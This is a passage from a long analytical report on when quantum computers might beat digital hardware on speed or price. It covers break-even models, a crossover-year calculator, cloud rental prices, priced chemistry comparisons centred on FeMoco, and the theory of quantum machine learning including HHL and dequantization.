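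Babbush and most of his co-authors worked at Google, and Hoefler and colleagues mainly at Microsoft. Both companies are developing quantum computers and would benefit from a wider range of applications, so the papers' pessimism is more credible than a competitor's would be. Most of the assumptions in both papers also favour the quantum computer. For example, *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* ignores the time that additions take.

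The argument is strongest when the digital algorithm divides easily among processors. If each operation in a function must wait for the one before it, Hoefler and colleagues estimate that the quadratic budget rises to several thousand floating-point operations, though they call this case extremely unrealistic. Better circuits can also bring the crossover closer. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) examines how banks price the risk that a trading partner defaults, and its circuits give a less pessimistic result than Babbush and colleagues' result. Even with those circuits, the quantum computer has an advantage only when the bank needs a very accurate answer.

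Larger speedups would avoid the problem, but few are known. Babbush and colleagues cite a quartic speedup for finding a hidden signal in a noisy, many-dimensional table of data. Theorists have proved that speedups cannot exceed quartic for functions that an algorithm can only query, without using any structure inside them. Any larger speedup has to exploit the structure of a particular problem, as Shor's algorithm does.

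### A calculator for the crossover year

Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator*, turned the tortoise-and-hare model into a web tool that estimates the first year in which a problem will both fit on a quantum computer and run faster there than on digital hardware of the same price. Users enter the number of steps the quantum and digital algorithms each take, a company's roadmap for physical qubits, the number of physical qubits per logical qubit, the slowdown of a quantum operation compared with one digital processor, and the number of digital processors that the price of the quantum computer would buy. They can also set yearly rates of improvement and a penalty for qubits that interact only with their neighbours.

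A second test estimates the year when the quantum computer becomes cheaper per job, which may come later. It compares the total number of digital operations, however many processors share them, with the product of three numbers: the quantum steps, the logical qubits, and the price ratio of a quantum operation to a digital one. If that ratio is 10^8 and any two qubits can interact, a quantum search becomes cheaper at about 4 × 10^19 entries.

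The published results use only the speed test. They cover three companies and assume that each quantum computer costs as much as 100 million digital processors.

| | IBM | IonQ | QuEra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Superconducting circuits | Trapped ions | Neutral atoms |
| Slowdown against one processor | 6,000 | 300 million | 126,000 |
| Physical qubits per logical qubit | 264 | 32 | 100 |
| First advantage in search | 2030 | 2030 | 2025 |
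| First advantage in factoring | 2032 | 2029 | 2026 |
| Factoring a 2,048-bit key | 2034 | 2033 | 2028 |

Mejia and colleagues consider the roadmaps too optimistic, especially QuEra's, and no quantum computer beat digital hardware at search in 2025. A more basic problem with the search dates is that the model sets no limit on how long a run may take. QuEra's slowdown is 126,000 against one processor and 1.3 × 10^13 against 100 million processors. By the formula above, a quantum search has to take that many steps to break even. The slowdown implies 25 microseconds per step, so the run would last ten years. For the 2030 dates, the same calculation gives about five months on IBM's machine and more than ten million years on IonQ's.

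The paper avoids this in its sensitivity tests by fixing the list at 10^20 entries, roughly the number of guesses that a future Bitcoin-mining centre could check per second. With the default settings, the equations then give dates in the 2050s for IBM and QuEra and in the 2090s for IonQ. Even at those dates, the quantum computer would need 10^10 steps, or 28 hours at 10 microseconds per step, to search a list that the mining centre could check in about a second.

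The dates for factoring a 2,048-bit key vary much less with the assumed slowdown. Any quantum computer large enough for the job would immediately outperform digital computers, so the date depends mainly on how fast the number of logical qubits grows. For search, the date depends mainly on speed, the number of digital processors and the length of the list.

### Where the models are weakest

The slowdown factor, C, is largely a guess. Choi and colleagues found that a 5-gigahertz processor was 2,500 times faster than one of IBM's quantum computers, and that a dollar of cloud computing bought a million times more digital operations than quantum ones. They assumed that error correction would multiply the number of quantum gates by 100. That gives a C of about 250,000 for speed and 100 million for price, and they chose a million as their base case. But economic advantage compares machines of similar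 cost, so the price figure seems more appropriate. Using it raises the crossover for search from 10^12 to 10^16 entries.

Even the price figure is probably too low. A factor of 100 is reasonable for the extra time that error correction takes, but it leaves out most of the extra hardware. In a surface code of distance 21, a logical operation that lasts 21 rounds uses more than 30,000 physical two-qubit gates, not counting magic states.

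The calculator also derives its slowdowns by multiplying the time of a physical gate by 100. That puts a logical operation on QuEra's hardware at 25 microseconds, although one round of error correction on neutral atoms currently takes several milliseconds. On the other hand, 100 million processors may be too many to compare some quantum computers against. The priced comparisons cover the actual cost of machine time separately.

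Data loading is another gap. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that reading a list of N entries takes N steps, which would wipe out the advantage of a √N search. Hoefler and colleagues give their quantum computer an input rate of 1 gigabit per second, compared with 10,000 for the digital chip. At 1 gigabit per second, loading a trillion one-bit entries would take 1,000 seconds. With C = 10^6, searching that list takes either computer 10 seconds, so the digital computer would finish long before the quantum computer had its data. Reusing the list for many searches would spread out the loading time, but it requires a memory that the quantum computer can query in superposition, which Hoefler and colleagues expect to need error correction too.

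A quantum computer doesn't need to load a list if a short program can generate the entries. For instance, it can test the roughly 10^12 combinations of 40 yes-or-no variables this way. But the number of combinations is a poor guide to how hard the problem is for a digital computer, because good solvers use the problem's constraints to rule out large groups at once.

The annealing example has the same weakness. The quantum computer breaks even against one core only if the digital algorithm needs 4 × 10^15 steps, but Babbush and colleagues note that most 512-variable problems take far fewer. A hard enough problem would have to be larger, which makes each quantum step slower. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US government workshop, makes the more general point that overheads can limit the quantum advantage to problems much larger than anyone needs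 to solve.

Formulas for growth can also differ greatly from real operation counts. Choi and colleagues use one for the number field sieve and calibrate it against a 2020 factoring record. This calibration implies that one core does between 10^24 and 10^25 operations per year, but a 5-gigahertz core has only about 1.6 × 10^17 clock cycles in a year. The discrepancy barely affects the conclusion for a 2,048-bit key, because the quantum computer's lead there is enormous. But it makes the model unreliable for finding the smallest number worth factoring on a quantum computer, and Choi and colleagues warn that their estimates are rough for such cases.

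### A moving target

Digital hardware is also improving, especially AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% per year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Computing power per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The data end in 2025 and use peak speeds and purchase prices, so the gain on a particular job may differ.

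Renters have not always seen these savings. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) reports that the median hourly price of the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the mix of chips on offer changed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers competing for scarce capacity. Such a shortage makes quantum computers look better for a time, but the trend in chip performance matters more over a decade.

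At 49% growth per year, a dollar buys 54 times as much digital computing after ten years. If quantum hardware did not improve, C would rise by the same factor. The crossover time would then be 54 times as long for a quadratic speedup and about four times as long for a quartic one, while an exponential speedup would need a problem only about six units larger. To keep the quadratic crossover time constant, a quantum computer of fixed price would have to become 22% faster every year. This is less than 49% because the crossover time falls with the square of the quantum computer's speed.

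Choi and colleagues expected quantum hardware to improve faster than digital hardware, partly because digital progress was slowing. The calculator's default setting likewise has the cost of quantum operations falling by 10% per year relative to digital ones. If digital price-performance keeps growing by 49% per year, quantum price-performance would have to grow by about 66% per year to match that default.

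The total supply of digital computing matters when a quantum computer has to beat every digital machine, whatever its price. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold per year. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, the faster successors to the A100. For a job that divides perfectly among chips, competing with this data centre instead of one A100 would make the crossover time more than a million times longer for a quadratic speedup and more than a hundred times longer for a quartic one.

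For quadratic speedups, the crossover would be far off even with very rapid quantum progress. In the calculator's example of a search through 10^20 entries, QuEra's hardware starts behind by a factor of about 1,260. If quantum price-performance doubled every year from 2025 and digital price-performance kept growing by 49% a year, the quantum computer would catch up in about 2049.

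## Priced comparisons, with chemistry as the test case

The break-even models rely on a guess about what a quantum operation costs, but customers already pay known prices to rent and buy quantum computers. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these prices to compare quantum and digital computing on seven molecular systems. For six of them, digital computing would stay cheaper even if a fault-tolerant machine with millions of qubits cost no more per hour than a 36-qubit machine does today. For the seventh, FeMoco, the result depends on how chemists do the digital calculation.

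### What quantum computing costs now

Amazon's cloud service rents quantum computers from several makers, by the reserved hour or by the run. The prices in the table come from AWS's *Amazon Braket Pricing*, except those in the last row, which are converted from IBM's advertised per-minute prices.

| Machine | Hardware | Price per hour | Price per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuEra Aquila | Neutral atoms | $2,500 | $0.01 |
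| IQM Garnet | Superconducting circuits | $3,000 | $0.00145 |
| IQM Emerald | Superconducting circuits | $4,000 | $0.0016 |
| Rigetti Cepheus | Superconducting circuits | $4,100 | $0.000425 |
| AQT IBEX-Q1 | Trapped ions | $4,800 | $0.0235 |
| IonQ Forte | Trapped ions | $7,000 | $0.08 |
| IBM's cloud machines | Superconducting circuits | $2,880 to $5,760 | Not sold by the run |

Amazon adds 30 cents for each batch of runs. A run on IonQ's machine costs 188 times as much as one on Rigetti's, but an hour costs only 1.7 times as much, probably because operations on ions are slow, so each run takes longer. IBM gives its lowest rate to customers who buy at least 5,200 minutes a year, which costs about $250,000.

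Large jobs are expensive at these rates. PostQuantum describes a 2026 simulation of proteins in water that used two IBM processors over 100 hours. At IBM's list prices, 100 hours would cost between $288,000 and $576,000, although the billed time may differ from the elapsed time. Two supercomputers did most of the calculation, and their time would cost extra.

List prices have not fallen in three years. IonQ opened Forte to the public through Amazon's reservation programme in December 2023, according to a press release in The Quantum Insider, *IonQ Forte Now Available Through The Amazon Braket Direct Program* (2023). Constellation Research's *AWS launches Braket Direct with dedicated quantum computing instances, access to experts* gives hourly launch prices of $7,000 for IonQ, $3,000 for Rigetti and $2,500 for QuEra. IonQ and QuEra still charge the same, and Rigetti has raised its price. The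 machines have improved since the launch, so customers get somewhat more for their money.

Some customers buy a whole machine. Rigetti took orders for two nine-qubit systems totalling about $5.7 million (The Quantum Insider, *Rigetti Announces Purchase Orders for Two Quantum Computing Systems*, 2025), or roughly $317,000 per qubit. *How many quantum computers have been sold?* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) counts 204 publicly disclosed deals since 2013, with a median value of about $10 million. Most buyers were supercomputing centres, research institutions and government laboratories. The count includes leases and research contracts, so the median is only a rough guide to the price of a machine.

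### Prices charged and costs incurred

Vendors supply nearly all of these figures, and their costs can't be worked out from their prices. The purchase price of a $10 million machine works out to $228 an hour if it runs nonstop for five years. Vendors' hourly prices are ten to thirty times higher, and probably also have to cover staff, maintenance and idle time. But customers pay for only a small part of what the companies spend. Quantinuum had revenue of $30.9 million and a net loss of $192.6 million in 2025, according to the stock-market filing summarised in The Quantum Insider's *Honeywell-Backed Quantinuum Files for Landmark Quantum IPO* (2026). Much of its spending went into research on future machines, so the loss doesn't give the cost of a machine-hour either.

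Electricity is currently a minor expense. *Quantum Monte Carlo for Economics* (Skavysh, Priazhkina and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Bank of Canada and the quantum computing company Xanadu, cites a power draw of 26 kilowatts for Sycamore, the Google processor behind the 2019 quantum advantage claim. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $2.60 an hour. The paper suggests that quantum computers might beat digital hardware on energy or money before they beat it on speed. It roughly estimates that a quantum computer uses as much power as about 1,000 CPUs and costs as much to rent as 1,000 to 10,000 CPUs. These figures do not account for how much useful work each machine can do.

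Nobody has built a large fault-tolerant quantum computer, so there is no price or measured power draw for one. If Gidney's 900,000-qubit factoring machine used as much power per qubit as Sycamore, about half a kilowatt, it would draw about 440 megawatts and use $44,000 worth of electricity an hour. The real figures should be much lower, because many qubits can share one refrigerator. But power per qubit would have to fall to less than a sixth of Sycamore's just to keep the electricity bill below the $7,000 an hour that Koh and colleagues assume for the whole machine.

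### Pricing seven molecular systems

Koh and colleagues set out to find the ground-state energy, the lowest energy a molecule's electrons can have. Electrons occupy orbitals, each of which holds up to two. Chemists usually pick out the orbitals that matter most, called the active space, and treat the rest more simply. A determinant is one way of assigning the electrons to the orbitals, and the ground state is a weighted combination of determinants. The standard FeMoco model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which allows about 4 × 10^35 determinants, far too many for any computer to list.

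The two digital solvers in the study, SHCI and TrimCI, keep only the determinants that matter. SHCI starts from a likely determinant, adds others that interact strongly with those it already has, recalculates the energy and repeats. It then estimates the combined effect of those it left out. TrimCI adds determinants the same way but also removes those that turn out to have little weight, so it needs less memory. The team ran the solvers on 26 benchmark problems, 18 of which were versions of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. The others were FeMoco, two iron-sulfur clusters and five models of ruthenium catalysts.

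For the price comparison, the team chose seven demanding systems and estimated how much digital computation it would take to reduce the part of the energy that is itself an estimate to 1.6 thousandths of a hartree, or about 1 kilocalorie per mole. Chemists call this chemical accuracy, and it matters because reaction rates are very sensitive to energy. Langkabel, Tarocco and colleagues (2026) note in *exa-dmrg* that an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate at body temperature by a factor of ten.

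The quantum computer would use phase estimation, an algorithm that starts from an approximate ground state and reads out its energy. Koh and colleagues assumed a machine made of linked ion-trap modules that takes 100 microseconds for each round of surface-code error correction. They calculated its runtime for each system and then the break-even price, which is the hourly price of the whole quantum computer at which both methods cost the same:

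break-even price = (core-hours × price per core-hour) / quantum runtime in hours

The comparison uses Amazon's prices of $0.04125 per core-hour, based on $7.92 an hour for a server with 192 processor cores, and $7,000 an hour for IonQ's Forte quantum computer. At these prices, an hour on Forte costs as much as an hour on about 170,000 cores, so the quantum computer is cheaper only if it finishes sooner than 170,000 cores would. This comparison is much easier for the quantum computer than the one in the calculator by Mejia and colleagues, which uses 100 million processors.

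| System | Orbitals | Quantum runtime | Break-even price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron-sulfur cluster Fe2S2 | 20 | 0.02 days | Under $70 |
| Iron-sulfur cluster Fe4S4 | 36 | 1.04 days | About $170 |
| Ruthenium catalyst, small model | 56 | 1.00 days | Under $70 |
| Cytochrome P450 | 58 | 0.87 days | Under $1,388 |
| FeMoco | 76 | 1.38 days | $721 to $12,114 |
| Ruthenium catalyst, medium model | 100 | 4.80 days | About $0.11 |
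| Ruthenium catalyst, large model | 150 | 8.70 days | Up to $1,388 |

At $7,000 an hour, digital computing is cheaper for every system except possibly FeMoco. Among the other six, the cost gap is smallest for the large ruthenium model, where the quantum computer would cost about five times as much as digital computing.

The medium ruthenium model has nearly three times as many orbitals as Fe4S4, but its break-even price is about 1,500 times lower. By the formula, the digital calculation costs about $4,200 for Fe4S4 and $13 for the ruthenium model. Three processor cores would finish the ruthenium calculation as quickly as the quantum computer. Fe4S4 has many unpaired electrons on its iron atoms, so a great many determinants matter. In the ruthenium systems, a single determinant carries 82% to 90% of the weight, and the solver can treat the rest as small corrections. The quantum algorithm gains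 little from this simplicity, and it takes more than four times as long for the ruthenium model as for Fe4S4 because the model has more orbitals.

The number of orbitals is therefore a poor guide to where a quantum computer will overtake a digital one, which models based on problem size are meant to predict. Size still matters among similar molecules, since the large ruthenium model has by far the highest break-even price of the three.

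These results are less certain for cytochrome P450, FeMoco and the large ruthenium model, because the solver had not reached the target and the team extrapolated the remaining work. But one sufficiently accurate digital method is enough to show that digital computing is cheaper, while a quantum computer has to beat the best digital method available. A better solver than SHCI could therefore only lower the six break-even prices.

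### FeMoco as a worked example

FeMoco became a test for quantum computers after a 2016 article by researchers at Microsoft estimated the quantum resources needed to calculate its ground-state energy. Garnet Chan, a chemist at Caltech, writes in Quantum Frontiers' *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (2026) that a laptop could solve the original 54-orbital model in a few hours, because the model's ground state lacked the unpaired electrons that make the real molecule difficult. In 2019, Chan's group proposed the 76-orbital model that most later quantum estimates use.

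The group also solved this problem, in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026), released in January. They began with the many ways FeMoco's electrons might be arranged. The spins on the seven iron atoms can point up or down in 35 relevant patterns. Each pattern allows 18 ways of distributing charge among the atoms, and the extra electrons can occupy different orbitals, which gives 78,750 starting points in all. A method that takes little computation narrowed these to 840, and increasingly accurate methods narrowed them further, leaving three candidates for the most demanding calculations.

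Two independent methods, coupled-cluster theory and the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), then gave energies that differ by about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. With a more cautious treatment of the uncertainty, the error in the energy is about 1.25 kilocalories per mole. Coupled-cluster theory starts from one arrangement of the electrons and adds corrections in which two, three, four or more electrons move together. DMRG arranges the orbitals in a chain and limits how much entanglement it keeps between neighbouring parts. A number called the bond dimension sets this limit, and raising it makes the result more accurate but requires more computation.

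Both predictions rely on extrapolation. At a bond dimension of 18,000, the largest the team ran, the DMRG energy was still 8.76 kilocalories per mole above the extrapolated value. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that no formal theory justifies the extrapolations. Bringing the DMRG energy itself within 1 kilocalorie per mole would take a bond dimension of about 393,000 and 4.08 billion core-hours.

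The break-even price depends heavily on whether a buyer accepts extrapolation. The quantum runtime is 1.38 days, or 33.1 hours. Without extrapolation, the classical calculation would take 4.08 billion core-hours. That would cost $168 million at $0.04125 per core-hour, so the break-even price is about $5 million per hour of quantum runtime. The calculation the team ran, with extrapolation, took 2.77 million core-hours, which lowers the break-even price to about $3,450 an hour.

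| Digital method for FeMoco | Core-hours | Cost | Break-even price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHCI, lowest projection | 580,000 | $24,000 | $721 |
| Coupled cluster with quadruple corrections in all 76 orbitals, projected | 894,000 | $37,000 | $1,100 |
| Monte Carlo guided by a neural network, completed | 1.36 million | $56,000 | $1,700 |
| DMRG with extrapolation, completed | 2.77 million | $114,000 | $3,450 |
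| SHCI, highest projection | 9.7 million | $401,000 | $12,114 |
| DMRG without extrapolation, projected | 4.08 billion | $168 million | $5.1 million |

Koh and colleagues calculated only the break-even prices in the two SHCI rows. The other four come from applying the same formula to the core-hours of other calculations. Some rows are also less certain than others because processor cores differ between machines, most clearly the Monte Carlo row. Koh and colleagues inferred its workload of 4.9 billion core-seconds from a run by Shang and colleagues that took 1.75 hours on 1,280 supercomputer nodes with 608 cores each. If one of those cores does a quarter of the work of a core that Amazon rents, the break-even price falls from $1,700 to about $425. *NNQS-AFQMC* (Xiao, Kan and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of Monte Carlo method, in which a random simulation moves step by step towards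 the ground state, guided by a trial state from a neural network. The accuracy of the result depends on the quality of that trial state.

The completed DMRG calculation is probably the most useful row, because chemists have already done the work and a second method supports its accuracy. The row still omits the cost of choosing the candidates, and the final energy also drew on the coupled-cluster results. The $5 million figure is much less realistic. Zhai and colleagues estimate that the supercomputer Frontier would finish the same job in 22.9 hours if it could run at full speed throughout, and $168 million is far too high a price for a day on one supercomputer. The discrepancy arises because most of Frontier's power is in its GPUs, which do this kind of arithmetic much more cheaply than rented processor cores.

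The SHCI projections are also uncertain. The lowest energy that Koh and colleagues reached for FeMoco was still about 68 kilocalories per mole above the DMRG estimate. The price range is based on extrapolating the estimated remainder. When they extrapolated the energy itself to the target instead, one formula gave a requirement of 3 × 10^12 determinants and another gave 6 × 10^27, compared with 4 × 10^8 in their largest calculation. The quantum computer would be cheaper under either formula, but only because SHCI and TrimCI are poor methods for this molecule.

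DMRG is getting faster. In each sweep, the program optimises every part of the chain once. One sweep at a bond dimension of 18,000 took Zhai and colleagues 138 hours on 24 processor nodes. On 30 November, Langkabel and colleagues reported FeMoco calculations on 256 GPUs that took about an hour per sweep and less than a day in all. They used a bond dimension of 10,000 in a more compact form, so the two times are not directly comparable. Renting 256 of the newest GPUs for a day would cost about $33,500 at the median price in Sarı's index, $5.45 per GPU-hour. Chemists would still need to extrapolate the energy. The team works at Algorithmiq, which develops software for quantum computers, so it has no obvious interest in making digital methods look good.

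AI chips can also do chemistry calculations, although these need high precision and the chips are fastest at low-precision arithmetic. PNNL's *AI Accelerators Deliver Accurate Models for Challenging Quantum Chemistry Calculations* (2026) describes software that combines low-precision operations to get high-precision results.

### How the assumptions affect the comparison

The reference price of $7,000 an hour strongly favours the quantum computer. Renting out a machine continuously at that price for five years would bring in $307 million. In Koh and colleagues' detailed hardware model, the FeMoco calculation needs 15.7 million physical qubits, so the owner could spend only about $20 per qubit over those five years, including power, staff and repairs, without losing money. Rigetti's nine-qubit machines cost about 16,000 times as much per qubit. Large machines should cost far less per qubit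 than small ones, but no evidence yet supports a fall of that size.

The comparison also favours the quantum computer because the break-even prices use 2026 digital prices, while a quantum computer of this size is unlikely to exist for years. Computing power per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year for AI chips. If chemists could take full advantage of that trend for ten years, even the top of Koh and colleagues' range for FeMoco would fall from $12,114 an hour to about $220.

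Other assumptions favour the digital side. A superconducting machine could complete a round of error correction about a hundred times faster than a trapped-ion machine. If the runtime fell by the same factor, every break-even price would rise a hundredfold, and Fe4S4 would be worth running on a quantum computer at up to $17,000 an hour. Digital computing would still be cheaper at the reference price for Fe2S2 and the two smaller ruthenium models. Better quantum algorithms would also raise the break-even prices. Zhai and colleagues cite an estimate of 8.6 hours for FeMoco, about a quarter of the runtime that Koh and colleagues calculated. With the shorter runtime, the break-even price against the completed DMRG calculation rises from $3,450 to $13,300.

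At $7,000 an hour, a quantum computer would therefore cost about as much as digital computing for FeMoco, but a machine able to solve it would probably be much more expensive. Quantum computing would be clearly cheaper only if its runtime fell a good deal faster than the cost of digital computing.

The formula also leaves out what the answer is worth. Advocates have often justified the FeMoco calculation by pointing out that fertiliser factories use a lot of energy to make ammonia, while bacteria make it at room temperature. Chan points out that most of the energy goes into breaking the strong bond between nitrogen atoms, and that bacteria arguably use more energy for this than a modern factory does. A better understanding of the enzyme bacteria use might still help chemists design a cleaner or more selective process, but that would take much more than calculating one ground-state energy.

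### The dispute over exponential advantage

If quantum computers had an exponential advantage in chemistry, as many researchers expected, prices would hardly matter for large enough molecules. A quantum computer can hold all of a molecule's determinants in superposition, even though their number grows exponentially with the number of orbitals, but phase estimation also needs a good starting state. The method returns the ground-state energy with a probability equal to the squared overlap between the starting state and the true ground state. If that probability is 1%, the computer needs about a hundred attempts.

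The usual plan is to find the starting state on a digital computer. Chan argues that quantum computers would then have an exponential advantage only for an unusual kind of molecule, one for which digital computers can easily find a good starting state but need exponentially more work to refine it. Chan sees no convincing evidence that molecules of interest to chemists behave this way. Finding a good starting state can itself be extremely hard, but quantum computers have no known general way around that. For FeMoco, most of the difficulty was in choosing among the 78,750 starting points, and standard methods could then refine the good ones.

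Koh and colleagues ran into the same problem with cytochrome P450. For one active space, the published DMRG energy was too high by about 20 kilocalories per mole. The calculation had probably settled into an excited state, but the usual tests showed it as converged. When the team repeated the calculation with one common ordering of the orbitals, all five random starts ended in the wrong state. All 15 runs with a different ordering, a better first guess or both found the lower energy. This is a weakness of digital methods and a good reason to check results with a second method. But a quantum computer would not have corrected the mistake, because the squared overlap between the wrong state and the right one was below 10^-10. Phase estimation from that starting state would need more than ten billion attempts on average to find the right one.

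The FeMoco result has not settled the matter. In Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026), James Whitfield, a quantum computing theorist at Dartmouth College, objects that twenty years of work on one molecule may produce a solution that doesn't transfer to others. Chan's group has used similar methods on clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms, which is some evidence that they do transfer, at least within this family. FeMoco also has more transition-metal atoms than any other enzyme cofactor, so biology offers no endless series of larger cofactors on which digital methods might eventually fail. Materials do offer such a series, but Chan notes that digital simulations of the ground state of the two-dimensional Hubbard model, a standard model of materials, have so far shown no exponential rise in difficulty with size.

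Digital computers caught up with the first random-circuit sampling experiment and then fell behind again. Chan rejects this as a precedent for FeMoco because theorists have strong evidence that sampling from random circuits is exponentially hard for digital computers, while the evidence for molecules is much weaker. The computation required by the coupled-cluster methods used for FeMoco grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

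Daniel Suess, a chemist at MIT who studies the enzyme, told Quanta Magazine that researchers were "not even close" to the main goal of explaining the whole reaction. The leading proposal for how it works has eight intermediate steps, and the calculation covers only the resting state. A great deal of work therefore remains for any computer, though much of it may not need chemical accuracy. Zhai and colleagues found that a method that needs far less computation picked out the same low-energy families of states, with an uncertainty of about 5 kilocalories per mole in their order.

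A quantum computer could be useful in chemistry without an exponential advantage. Given a good starting state, it can provide an energy with a known error, whereas chemists using digital computers have to rely on experience to judge the error of an extrapolation. A rough starting state is also easier to find than a full solution. Chan would welcome a polynomial or even a constant speedup if it were large enough. The hourly price matters most for speedups of this kind.

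Whitfield expects the real advantage to come from simulating how molecules change over time. The starting state can then be simple, while the entanglement a digital method has to track usually grows as the simulation runs. Koh and colleagues also suggest looking beyond ground states, for example at the motion of electrons. Their seven break-even prices are all for ground-state energies, so they don't test this.

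## What theory says about machine learning on quantum computers

Quantum computers suit problems with a small input and a hard calculation, and they are slow at both reading data and simple arithmetic. A chemist can describe FeMoco to a computer in a few million numbers, and nearly all the work is in calculating what follows from them. Training a large AI model, by contrast, takes an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions on trillions of pieces of ordinary data. Theorists have looked for ways round this mismatch since 2009 and have proved some advantages, but none that would speed up the training of a large language model.

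### The arithmetic of training

A language model is trained on tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict each token, the computer multiplies numbers representing the preceding text by the model's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. It then compares the prediction with the actual token and works backwards to find how each parameter should change. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses this rule to estimate that training Trinity Large took 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Trinity Large is an open model that uses 13 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and reports that the computing used in such runs has grown about fivefold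 per year since 2020.

Digital computers do this by working in parallel. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 GPUs and use about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. That is more than 10^20 operations per second. Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) reports that GPT-4's original training took 90 to 100 days, but that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre could do 23 runs of that size in a month.

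A quantum computer that takes 10 microseconds per logical step would need about three years to read 10 trillion tokens once, at one step per token. Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical machine would need about two trillion years to repeat the multiplications in Trinity Large's digital training. A thousand quantum processors could share the reading and finish it in just over a day, but no plausible number of them could do the arithmetic. A quantum computer could therefore help only with an algorithm that avoids most of the arithmetic, and preferably most of the reading too.

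### Solving equations in superposition

Much of machine learning relies on linear algebra. Fitting a simple model to data, for example, can mean solving the equation Ax = b, where the matrix A and the vector b come from the data and x holds the model's weights. With N unknowns, a digital computer has to handle at least N numbers. In 2009, Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm, now called HHL, whose number of steps grows only logarithmically with N.

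HHL stores b in the amplitudes of a quantum register. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes, so they can hold about a billion numbers this way. A symmetric matrix has directions, called eigenvectors, along which it simply multiplies a vector by a number, the eigenvalue. Solving the equation means splitting b into its components along these directions and dividing each component by its eigenvalue. HHL does this for all directions at once, using the phase estimation routine that quantum chemists use to find energies. The register ends up with amplitudes proportional to the entries of x.

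Dividing by very small eigenvalues turns small errors in the corresponding directions into large errors in the answer. The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, in absolute size. The running time of the original algorithm grows roughly with κ², and that of the best later versions with κ. Matrices with a large condition number are common in machine learning (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026, *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*).

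### Getting data in and answers out

The logarithmic running time also assumes that the algorithm can look up entries of A and b in superposition. Ordinary memory can't do this, and the proposed alternative is quantum random access memory (QRAM). Loading N bits takes about N gates, because each gate can carry only a fixed amount of information. A QRAM would be fast because it would run these gates in parallel, using about N extra qubits. For 10 trillion tokens, at a thousand physical qubits per logical qubit, it would need 10^16 physical qubits, about ten billion times as many as Gidney's factoring machine. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, add that correcting errors on so many qubits might take about N digital processors, which could often solve the original problem without the quantum computer.

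The alternative, quantum read-only memory (QROM), is a circuit that works through the entries one after another. It needs few extra qubits, but each lookup takes about N steps, and a digital memory still has to hold the data. Consider a system with a billion unknowns, ten nonzero entries in each row of the matrix and a condition number of a million. A good quantum solver would make about a million lookups of 10^10 steps each, which would take about 3,000 years at 10 microseconds per step. If the eigenvalues are all positive, the number of passes a standard digital method makes through the matrix is roughly the square root of the condition number, or 1,000. That is 10^13 multiplications, which one AI chip could finish in a minute or so.

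Reading out the answer is the other bottleneck. Measuring 30 qubits that encode a billion numbers gives only 30 bits, and recovering all of x would take about as many repetitions as x has entries. HHL is therefore useful only when a summary of the solution, such as a weighted average, is enough. Training normally has to produce all of a model's parameters, and Trinity Large has 400 billion.

Some problems avoid these overheads because their data can be generated from a short description. One is the hidden-signal problem for which Babbush and colleagues cite a quartic speedup. Another is analysing the shape of a cloud of data points, where recent work suggests the speedup is usually a small polynomial factor rather than the exponential one that once seemed possible. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, wrote in July 2026 that quantum linear algebra had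 no known end-to-end exponential speedup for any specific problem. They think a truly fast data loader could change this.

### Dequantization

Even with a perfect data loader, many proposed speedups would be much smaller than they first appeared. In 2018 Ewin Tang examined a quantum algorithm for recommending products, which was then one of the best candidates for an exponential speedup in machine learning. The algorithm works on a large table of customers and products, and assumes that customers' tastes reduce to a few types. Tang found a digital algorithm whose running time also grows only with the logarithm of the table's size.

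The digital method relies on the same assumption about access to the data as the quantum one. Suppose a quantum computer can quickly prepare a state with amplitudes proportional to the numbers 3 and 4. Measuring that state gives the first position with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. A digital computer can draw positions with exactly these probabilities if it has stored the squares and their partial sums in a tree, and each draw takes about log N steps. These draws turn out to be enough for a good deal of linear algebra. To estimate the product x·y of two long vectors, for instance, the computer draws a position i with probability x_i²/‖x‖² and calculates

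‖x‖² × y_i / x_i

The average over many draws is x·y. The number of draws needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the vectors. Tang's algorithm uses similar sampling to pick a small part of the table, finds the main types of taste there, and draws a recommendation from the result.

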